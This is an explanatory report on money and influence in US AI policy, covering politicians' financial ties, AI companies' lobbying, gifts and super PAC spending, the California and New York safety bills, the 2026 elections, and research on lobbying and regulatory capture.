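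Fisman and colleagues credited American institutions with limiting what a powerful official can do for his friends. That is plausible, since courts, Congress, procurement rules and the press all make favours harder to give and easier to discover. *Sudden Death*, Vanderbilt University's summary of research on politicians who died unexpectedly, is consistent with this. It reports that connected companies lost more value after the deaths in countries with a reputation for corruption. The comparison between Suharto and Cheney is weaker evidence, because Suharto had ruled Indonesia for three decades while Cheney was a vice president, and sitting on the same board as someone is a looser tie than being his son.

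American institutions also seem to constrain officials less in a crisis. In November 2008 news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) found that financial companies with ties to him gained about 12% relative to other financial companies over ten trading days. The paper measured ties by past meetings, shared membership of non-profit boards and, more crudely, a New York headquarters. The connected companies lost some value in January 2009, when tax problems threatened Geithner's confirmation.

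Acemoglu and colleagues proposed that an official with wide powers and little time would ask people he already knew for advice, and hire some of them. They did not think investors expected corruption. One of the colleagues, James Kwak, developed the idea of cultural capture, but they did not think it could explain this result, because a general sympathy for Wall Street would have helped large banks whether or not Geithner knew their executives.

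Price movements reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what officials later do. Business results are more direct evidence. *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (Szakonyi 2018) examines 2,703 Russian companies whose directors ran for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013. It compares companies whose directors won with those whose directors lost, concentrating on close races. Candidates who narrowly win should be much like those who narrowly lose, in both beliefs and ability, so this design deals better than any of the American voting studies with the problem of the congresswoman who used to design chips.

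A director's winning a seat raised the company's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over one term. These effects are large, but they apply to companies whose directors were in close races, in a country with weaker courts and a less free press than the United States.

*Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms*, a study of close races for Congress, found the opposite result. Companies linked to a candidate's former classmates lost 3.2% of their stock-market value in the week after he won. The paper attributes the loss to the closer scrutiny that comes with higher office, which can make favours harder to give. The two results are not directly comparable, because a director has more reason to help his own company than an old classmate's.

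### Profits from trading

A politician can profit from office without changing any decision, for example by buying a company's shares after learning in advance that it will win a contract. He can also change a decision to protect shares he already owns, without making a trade. Studies of trading profits are therefore mainly about what politicians know, and they are weak evidence about why they decide as they do.

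Alan Ziobrowski and his co-authors started the modern debate in 2004 with a study of US senators' trades between 1993 and 1998. A portfolio that copied the senators' purchases beat the market by about 0.85 percentage points a month. In 2013, Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller studied the portfolios of members of Congress from 2004 to 2008 and found instead that, on average, members would have done better in an index fund. Their 2014 follow-up, *Political Capital*, described members as "rather mediocre investors", though it found that they invested disproportionately in local companies and campaign donors.

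More recent data support the view that the typical member has no special skill. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) covers the trades of every member and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023. On average, their portfolios matched the market at best. Their choices followed analysts' recommendations, and their timing followed the mood of small investors on social media. The data begin in the year Congress passed the STOCK Act, so they can't show whether members traded more profitably before it. The average could also hide a few people who do very well.

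Congressional leaders may be the few members whose investments do unusually well. *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compared members who became leaders, such as Speakers, whips and caucus chairs, with similar members who did not. The two groups earned similar returns before the promotions, but afterwards the leaders' returns were 47 percentage points a year higher.

That estimate rests on only twenty leaders who traded both before and after promotion, so a few very successful trades could greatly affect it. The data run from the mid-1990s to 2021. Some of the accompanying evidence is harder to attribute to luck. *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (Wei and Zhou, 2025), a summary of their research, reports that leaders' trades were more profitable when their own party controlled the chamber. It also reports that companies were more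 likely to face investigations or hearings in the months after leaders sold shares in them.

Wei and Zhou found that after a leader bought a company's shares, the leader's party became more likely to vote for bills that helped the company and against bills that would hurt it. They also found that the company won more federal contracts over the next one to two years, including a larger share awarded without competition. The leaders may have used their influence to help companies they had invested in, or they may have bought the shares because they already knew which bills and contracts were coming. Wei and Zhou regard either as a serious problem, but the investment would have changed a decision only in the first case.

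### From legislators to a president

A president differs from the people in these studies in ways that could make his investments influence his decisions more or less than theirs do. He can sign an order or approve an export licence alone, so his decision affects his investments far more than one vote in 435 affects a representative's. That would give a selfish president more to gain than a selfish legislator from letting his holdings guide his decisions. Party leaders in Congress, who control which bills come to a vote, are a closer comparison than ordinary members, but the data include only twenty of them.

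Investors appear to value a president's attention. Brown and Huang, in research summarised by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that companies' shares rose about 0.9% more than expected around their executives' visits to the White House. Meetings with the president and his closest aides accounted for most of the gain, and cancelled visits brought no significant gain. But this is evidence about access, which a president can give to companies he has never invested in.

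A president also faces much closer scrutiny than a representative. Peterson and Grose argue that legislators are freest to act in their own financial interest on complicated questions that voters don't follow closely. AI policy is complicated, but reporters examine Trump's Nvidia shares far more closely than a typical representative's bank shares. Scrutiny can deter a president who cares what voters think of his finances, but it is less likely to deter him if he thinks they already know and don't mind.

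The American voting studies found the largest effects in votes on bailouts, when shareholders could have lost almost everything. A rule that made AI developers test their models would cost Nvidia's shareholders much less than a bankruptcy, so politicians' investments may have less influence on such rules than on bailouts.

The evidence from Congress also mostly concerns listed shares, whereas several of the Trump family's most government-dependent interests are private businesses run by Donald Trump's sons. The closest parallels are the Indonesian companies linked to Suharto's children and the Russian companies whose directors won office. Courts and legislatures in those countries put weaker limits on those in power, so it would be a mistake to apply the figures of 23 points or 60% to an American president. The zero for Cheney doesn't prove that such ties are harmless, because Fisman and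 colleagues measured links through company boards, not family ownership.

Researchers can compare hundreds of representatives with one another, but they can't compare the president with a similar one who owns no AI shares, because there is only one president at a time. They could check whether he treats companies he holds shares in better than similar companies he doesn't, or whether his decisions change after trades in his accounts. Both would be difficult with a portfolio that includes most large American companies.

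It is a little easier to compare an adviser's positions before and after a sale, but David Sacks kept hundreds of other technology investments when he sold his holdings in xAI and Meta.

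## How does the AI industry spend money on politics, and what has it gained?

AI companies and their investors lobby officials, give money to causes the president supports, hire people from government and pay for election advertising. Policy has shifted in their favor most clearly in California and New York, where governors vetoed or weakened the strictest AI safety bills, though nobody has shown that the companies' money caused this. Their election spending had poor results in close races in 2026. Some of the industry's election spending came from a rival camp, backed by Anthropic and its staff, that wants more regulation.

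### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their lobbying spending every quarter. Meta reported $26.3 million for 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Amazon reported $17.9 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 spending. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million.

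Both developers have since spent more on lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic therefore spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

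These are small sums for such companies. Meta's lobbying cost roughly 0.01% of its 2025 revenue, which was about $200 billion. Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

A company's lobbying total covers every issue it lobbies on. The largest companies also have interests in privacy, online safety, digital taxes and copyright, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work specifically in 2025. That figure is also imprecise, because a firm that works on both AI and trade for one client reports a single fee.

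Lobbying reports list the subjects and the offices contacted, but not what the company asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's subjects. The filing alone doesn't show that Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued for looser controls, so some of the industry's lobbying on this issue works against the rest.

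### Gifts, trade groups and hiring

Trump's 2025 inaugural committee raised a record $239 million, according to its filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million, and Sam Altman of OpenAI gave $1 million of his own money. The law sets no limit on donations to inaugural committees.

In October 2025 the White House published a list of donors to the ballroom Trump is building on the site of the East Wing. The list included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but gave no amounts. One amount is public because YouTube, which Google owns, agreed to pay $22 million towards the ballroom to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. YouTube did not admit wrongdoing. The White House has defended the private gifts by saying they spare taxpayers the cost.

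All these companies want other things from the government besides light AI rules. Google, Meta and Amazon were fighting federal antitrust cases when they donated to the inauguration, and tariffs affect nearly every company that buys hardware. A company could give to the president's ballroom to help with any of this, or to stay on good terms with him.

Executives and companies have also given money to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. FEC records show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in September 2025. Technology and AI corporations gave it another $6 million, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*.

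Trade groups lobby for many companies, so a company can oppose a popular bill without doing so under its own name. They are often cheap to run. The Data Center Coalition, for example, spent $123,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $360,000 in the third, as states and towns began to resist new data centres.

People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from the AI data company Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the other direction, Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, as its president. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the same administration, to its board, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.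 Such people know how agencies work and whom to call, but the value of that knowledge does not appear in any filing.

### State safety laws

In 2024, California came close to enacting the country's first safety law for frontier AI. Senate Bill 1047, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose violation led to serious harm.

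OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned an AI developer, supported it. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size and ignored whether anyone was using them for something risky. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies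 as complying with California's rules if they already followed certain federal or European ones.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, a Democrat, and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. As passed, the bill banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

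Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), she also got them to weaken the reporting requirements, which brought the law closer to California's.

Both governors therefore moved policy towards what most of the big developers wanted. The companies' lobbying may well have contributed, but each governor had other reasons. California is home to most of the leading developers and depends on taxes from their staff and shareholders. Hochul could point to SB 53 as a model that another large Democratic state had already adopted, and companies can follow two similar laws more easily than two different ones.

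The companies that fought SB 1047 have also had setbacks. Two of the largest states now have binding rules for frontier developers, and the Senate left those states free to enforce them when it voted against a moratorium in July 2025.

### The super PACs

In August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, some of the AI industry's investors launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. The network supports a single set of national AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues that it was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state legislation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

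The network raised $80.8 million, according to FEC records compiled in *Leading the Future*, a page by the writer Molly White on Citation Needed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million together. However, the network told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. The difference may be pledges or money held by its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

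Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on advertising and other campaigning in 50 federal races: $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million opposing Democrats. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

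Meta runs its own political committees, mainly for state elections. It has said it wants to support candidates of either party who favour AI development over a patchwork of state rules. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million in one Meta committee and $20 million in another for California. Neither had spent anything by 22 June 2026. Two smaller committees, for Texas and Illinois, had spent $1.9 million.

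The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws without a federal replacement. It also has an arm for each party. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

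Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts. When it announced the second, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither could be used to influence any candidate's election. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the nonprofit had passed at least $15 million to the network's Democratic super PAC by September. Anthropic's gifts could not pay for that, but by covering the nonprofit's educational work they may have freed other donors' money for elections.

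Anthropic's staff face no such restriction. They had given the super PACs about $3.2 million by late October, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. That page's figures and Transformer's later ones together indicate that the network spent roughly $26 million on elections.

Voters who saw these advertisements often learned little about AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only in citing his support for investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but his victory is weak evidence of what his voters think of AI regulation.

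### The New York primary

Leading the Future spent more opposing Alex Bores than it spent on any other candidate. He was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Although the network came to support the amended RAISE Act, CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

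Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Some of its ads attacked his AI law as part of a patchwork of state rules, but it also attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its ICE work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, donated to Leading the Future.

Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. He warned that the spending would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Groups that favour AI regulation spent about $19 million supporting him, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Public First's Democratic arm provided $15 million of the $19 million, by Transformer's count.

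Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, by 35% of the vote to 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million Al proxy war over Alex Bores*. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Lasher had Nadler's backing and $10 million in advertising from a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Rogelberg writes that Lasher had been the favourite.

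Bores lost despite the $19 million on his side. With so much money on every side, the result can't show how many votes the attacks took from him. He might have lost without them, or he might have done worse without the attention they brought him.

Leading the Future gained little on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same agenda. On election night he told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you".

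The network may have cared less about this seat than about influencing other politicians who were watching the race. Kovacevich described such spending as partly a signal that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input can expect expensive opposition. Public First wants those legislators to know that they can also expect help. To test whether the threat works, researchers would have to count the bills that legislators stop introducing, and nobody has yet published such a count for AI.

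At least one legislator was not deterred. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

### The general election

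AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of it went to primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

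Leading the Future spent heavily in only one competitive general election, the Senate race in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Counts of its spending on her range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed the competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. The table shows the races in which AI groups had spent money, including on the same candidates in primaries.

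| Race | AI group | Spending | Position | Outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million | For the Republican | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | For the Republican | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 | For the Republican | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | For the Republican | Lost |
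| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Against the Republican | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First | $600,000 | Against the Republican | Won |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 | For the Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 | For the Republican | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | For the Republican | Lost |
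| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | For the Republican | Lost |

The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group whose Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that left-wing Democrats would regulate it for their own benefit.

Party explains the outcomes in the table better than AI policy does. The groups backed Republicans in eight of these cases and lost seven, including one of Public First's. They opposed Republicans twice and won both times. Democrats took control of Congress that night, so a group that had backed Republicans in close races for any reason would probably have done badly. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is a stronger conclusion than the table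 supports.

Leading the Future's overall record looks much better. CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. In the general election it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. A group can have a high success rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway, even if its advertising changes no votes.

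Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for Leading the Future, shows how large this effect can be. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that in 2026 Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. Supporting safe incumbents may still be worth the money, because they can remember who helped them even if they didn't need the help, and the win rate doesn't measure that kind of influence.

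Some people in the industry doubt the strategy. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. Leading the Future still finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

### Where the companies disagree

Leading the Future and Public First share some policy positions, despite $27 million of campaigning over one Manhattan seat. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. Leading the Future accepts New York's law in its final form. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be acceptable if Congress passed a comprehensive federal approach. The two groups disagree mainly about how much Congress must require of developers before it stops the states from acting.

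The networks also do not represent whole companies. Brockman and his wife are among Leading the Future's largest donors, while Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have given to Public First Action. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic, yet Nvidia has publicly opposed it over chip exports.

Critics have suggested that Anthropic backs rules that would help its own business, as White notes in her page on Public First. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it gave safety as its reason, citing the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and the risk of systems acting outside their users' control. Anthropic could be acting out of both self-interest and conviction, and so could the investors behind Leading the Future.

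Neither network has yet got what it most wants from Congress. Republicans have tried several times to override, or preempt, state AI laws and failed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in July that preemption would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party has since lost its majority. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing", which leaves room for a deal that pairs preemption with federal rules. Public First would have to persuade the new Congress to write those rules and persuade Trump to sign them.

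## What have studies of lobbying found, in general and on AI policy?

Donors and lobbyists get easier access to officials, but researchers have found little evidence that political donations change how legislators vote. Lobbying seems to work better for preserving existing policy than for changing it. The main studies of AI policy describe how companies try to influence officials, but none measures how far the companies succeed.

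### Donations and votes

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) updated his puzzle with newer figures. US defence companies and people linked to them gave candidates and parties $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. An earlier estimate implied that $192,000 of sugar industry donations in 1985 had saved a subsidy worth more than $1 billion a year.

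If donations bought policy at such prices, companies would donate more than they do. Forty percent of the Fortune 500, the US companies with the largest revenues, had no political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's managers can give limited sums to candidates. The average PAC donation was $1,700, below the legal limit of $10,000 per candidate over two years.

Political donations may have little effect on how members of Congress vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations from political action committees affect these votes. In three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Many of the studies couldn't establish whether donations changed votes, because groups tend to donate to legislators who already agree with them.

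They then ran their own test on the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave members of the House between 1978 and 1994. A member who always voted the Chamber's way scored 100. In the simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores across years, which held the member's general outlook constant, the effect of donations disappeared.

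Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most people donate to politics for the same reasons they give to charity, such as believing in the cause or being asked by a friend. This explanation fits the average individual donor in 2000, who gave about $115, much better than it fits the investors who gave Leading the Future $25 million each. The study also predates super PACs, which can take donations of any size.

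Votes are also only the last public stage of lawmaking, so they don't show whether a company persuaded a committee chair to drop a clause or not to hold a hearing. In a 1990 study of three bills in House committees, Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found that donations from interested groups were associated with more work on the bill, such as negotiating and offering amendments, by members who already leaned the group's way. The money seemed to buy more effort from allies rather than change members' positions.

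### What access is worth

Legislators may meet their donors often because they are friends or because donors ask more often than other people do, rather than because of the donations. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that addressed this problem. A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. All the members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices that they were donors. It told the other offices that they were constituents.

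Congressional offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4% of the time when they knew only that the attendees were constituents, and 12.5% of the time when they knew the attendees had donated. Statistical tests suggest the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, although the two percentages together represent only about eleven meetings.

In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman stressed that the visitors were ordinary donors, and reasoned that big donors would get access even more easily. They didn't test this, though it is plausible. Their results also don't establish the officials' motives. ThinkProgress quotes Kalla and Broockman as saying that officials might hope to raise money from donors, or might expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. They also didn't examine whether a meeting changed anyone's position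 on the bill.

Companies behave as if access is valuable. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had previously worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist. The fall was immediate and lasting. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about subjects such as tax or telecoms law, so clients had presumably been paying for the connection.

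Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi similarly found in 2014 that when a legislator moved to a committee with a different subject, lobbyists connected to him tended to take up that subject too. Lobbyists who relied on expertise would have had more reason to stay with the old subject.

On this evidence, AI companies that hire former officials are probably paying for their contacts as well as their knowledge, and those contacts will lose value as administrations change. But lobbyists' fees depend on what clients expect from a connection, so they can't be used to tell whether a policy changed.

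### Why delay is easier to buy than votes

A legislator can meet a donor for half an hour with hardly anyone noticing, but his votes are public, and his party and voters may punish him for them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists therefore spend most of their effort helping legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and political advice. This help doesn't change how those legislators vote, but it lets them get more done.

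Blocking a bill needs even less, because inaction is enough. Suppose a bill has to pass five stages, such as a committee, two chambers, a final compromise and the president's signature, and has an 80% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Opponents can halve that to 16% by cutting the chance at a single stage to 40%. To double the original 33%, supporters have to raise the chance at all five stages to about 92%.

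*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, 2009), the largest study of lobbying, examined a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington. It followed each issue for up to four years and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money did not win much more often than the other, partly because most disputes had wealthy groups on both sides.

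That finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Baumgartner and his colleagues pointed out that existing policy is the result of earlier disputes, and wealthy groups may have had the advantage in those. A company that already has the policy it wants only needs to spend money on keeping it.

In AI policy, this pull towards the status quo helps developers that oppose a federal safety statute, since they only need to keep Congress from passing one. It hurts companies that want federal preemption of state AI laws, because Congress would have to pass new legislation.

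Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) covers all the energy legislation before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and the sector's lobbying on it. Kang estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but earned companies an average return of more than 130%.

Lobbying can bring a company a high return while barely changing a policy's chance of passing, if the policy is worth enough to the company. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $1 million lobbying for a measure worth $500 million to it, which raises the measure's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The expected gain is $2.5 million, a return of 150%. Researchers checking whether measures with more lobbying pass more often would struggle to detect a difference that small.

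Kang's figures depend on a model of how companies decide what to spend, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the lobbying. Still, they are a better answer to Tullock than the comparison with charity, at least for lobbying. Companies may spend modest sums because the first few million dollars are well worth spending but each extra dollar changes little.

Agencies may be easier to influence than Congress. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted. This tendency was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The agencies may have yielded to pressure from businesses, or businesses may have sent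 them better arguments. The study left out rules that attracted very large numbers of comments, so its results apply best to obscure rules, and few proposals on frontier AI are likely to be obscure.

An agency can acknowledge a comment without following it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency referred to a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, especially from well-funded groups, so that their rules will survive in court.

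### What AI policy experts see

Much lobbying on AI happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who might have seen it. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, 13 with people in the United States and 4 with people in Europe. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

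The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. The experts chose these most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards certain problems and solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials, and invite them to dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, professorships and computing power |
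| Information management | 9 | Withhold information, or release only what helps them |
| Status | 7 | Rely on officials' respect for executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor articles and events, and cultivate journalists |

Experts described several kinds of agenda-setting, such as companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or presenting their own voluntary safety policies as the natural model for a law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, which they know far more about than officials do. Another expert complained that the focus on the text and images a model produces draws attention away from its use by police and armies.

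Some of these practices are hard to distinguish from ordinary argument. A company may warn about China because it believes China is a threat, and officials need someone to explain technical details. Wei and colleagues accept this and use "capture" only for influence that harms the public. Most of the experts they consulted did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

The experts mostly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors, and two doubted it. One of the two thought regulation added little to the barriers facing newcomers when a single training run costs billions of dollars. This is some evidence that corrosive capture was the greater worry in Washington at the time, although the public argument was largely about licences that would shut out start-ups.

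The ranking is probably out of date on donations and gifts. Only four experts called them an important channel, but they spoke a year before the inauguration gifts and about eighteen months before Leading the Future launched. One expert expected donations to matter later.

The numbers also measure respondents' opinions, so fifteen mentions of agenda-setting don't show that it changes laws more than donations do. Showing everyone the same table made the answers easy to compare, but it may have suggested answers that people wouldn't have given on their own. Leaving out the companies' own staff kept out a good deal of public relations, but it also excluded the people who know what the companies asked for.

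The experts interviewed disagreed about what AI regulation is for, so they had no shared standard for judging regulatory capture. They named 14 separate goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of influence in news reports. They first listed 27 "capture mechanisms", drawing on months of weekly discussions among seven experts and on earlier research, including work on tobacco, oil and drug companies. The list includes lobbying, bribery, the revolving door, hyping a technology, sponsoring conferences and complaining of unfair rules. It also includes officials owning part of a company they regulate.

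They then applied the list to 100 articles from two sources. Twenty-five came at random from a set that researchers had shared with one another in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. To find those, the team:

1. searched Google News for AI policy in the US, the EU and the UK, which gave 24,629 results;
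2. kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "openai", "musk", "antitrust" or "summit", which left 683;
3. picked out 181 that looked relevant and credible from their titles;
4. drew 75 of those at random, in proportion to the number from each period, and replaced any that turned out to be duplicates or off the subject.

Two members of the team read each article separately and marked every mechanism they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on. This left 249 instances in 89 articles.

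So much initial disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply. Discussion can correct a careless reading, but it can also favor the more persuasive colleague, so a different team might well arrive at a different number.

The choice of articles had a large effect too. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum and 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The forum's members had collected articles about influence on regulation, so they found a lot of it. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though searching for titles containing company names also favors stories about companies.

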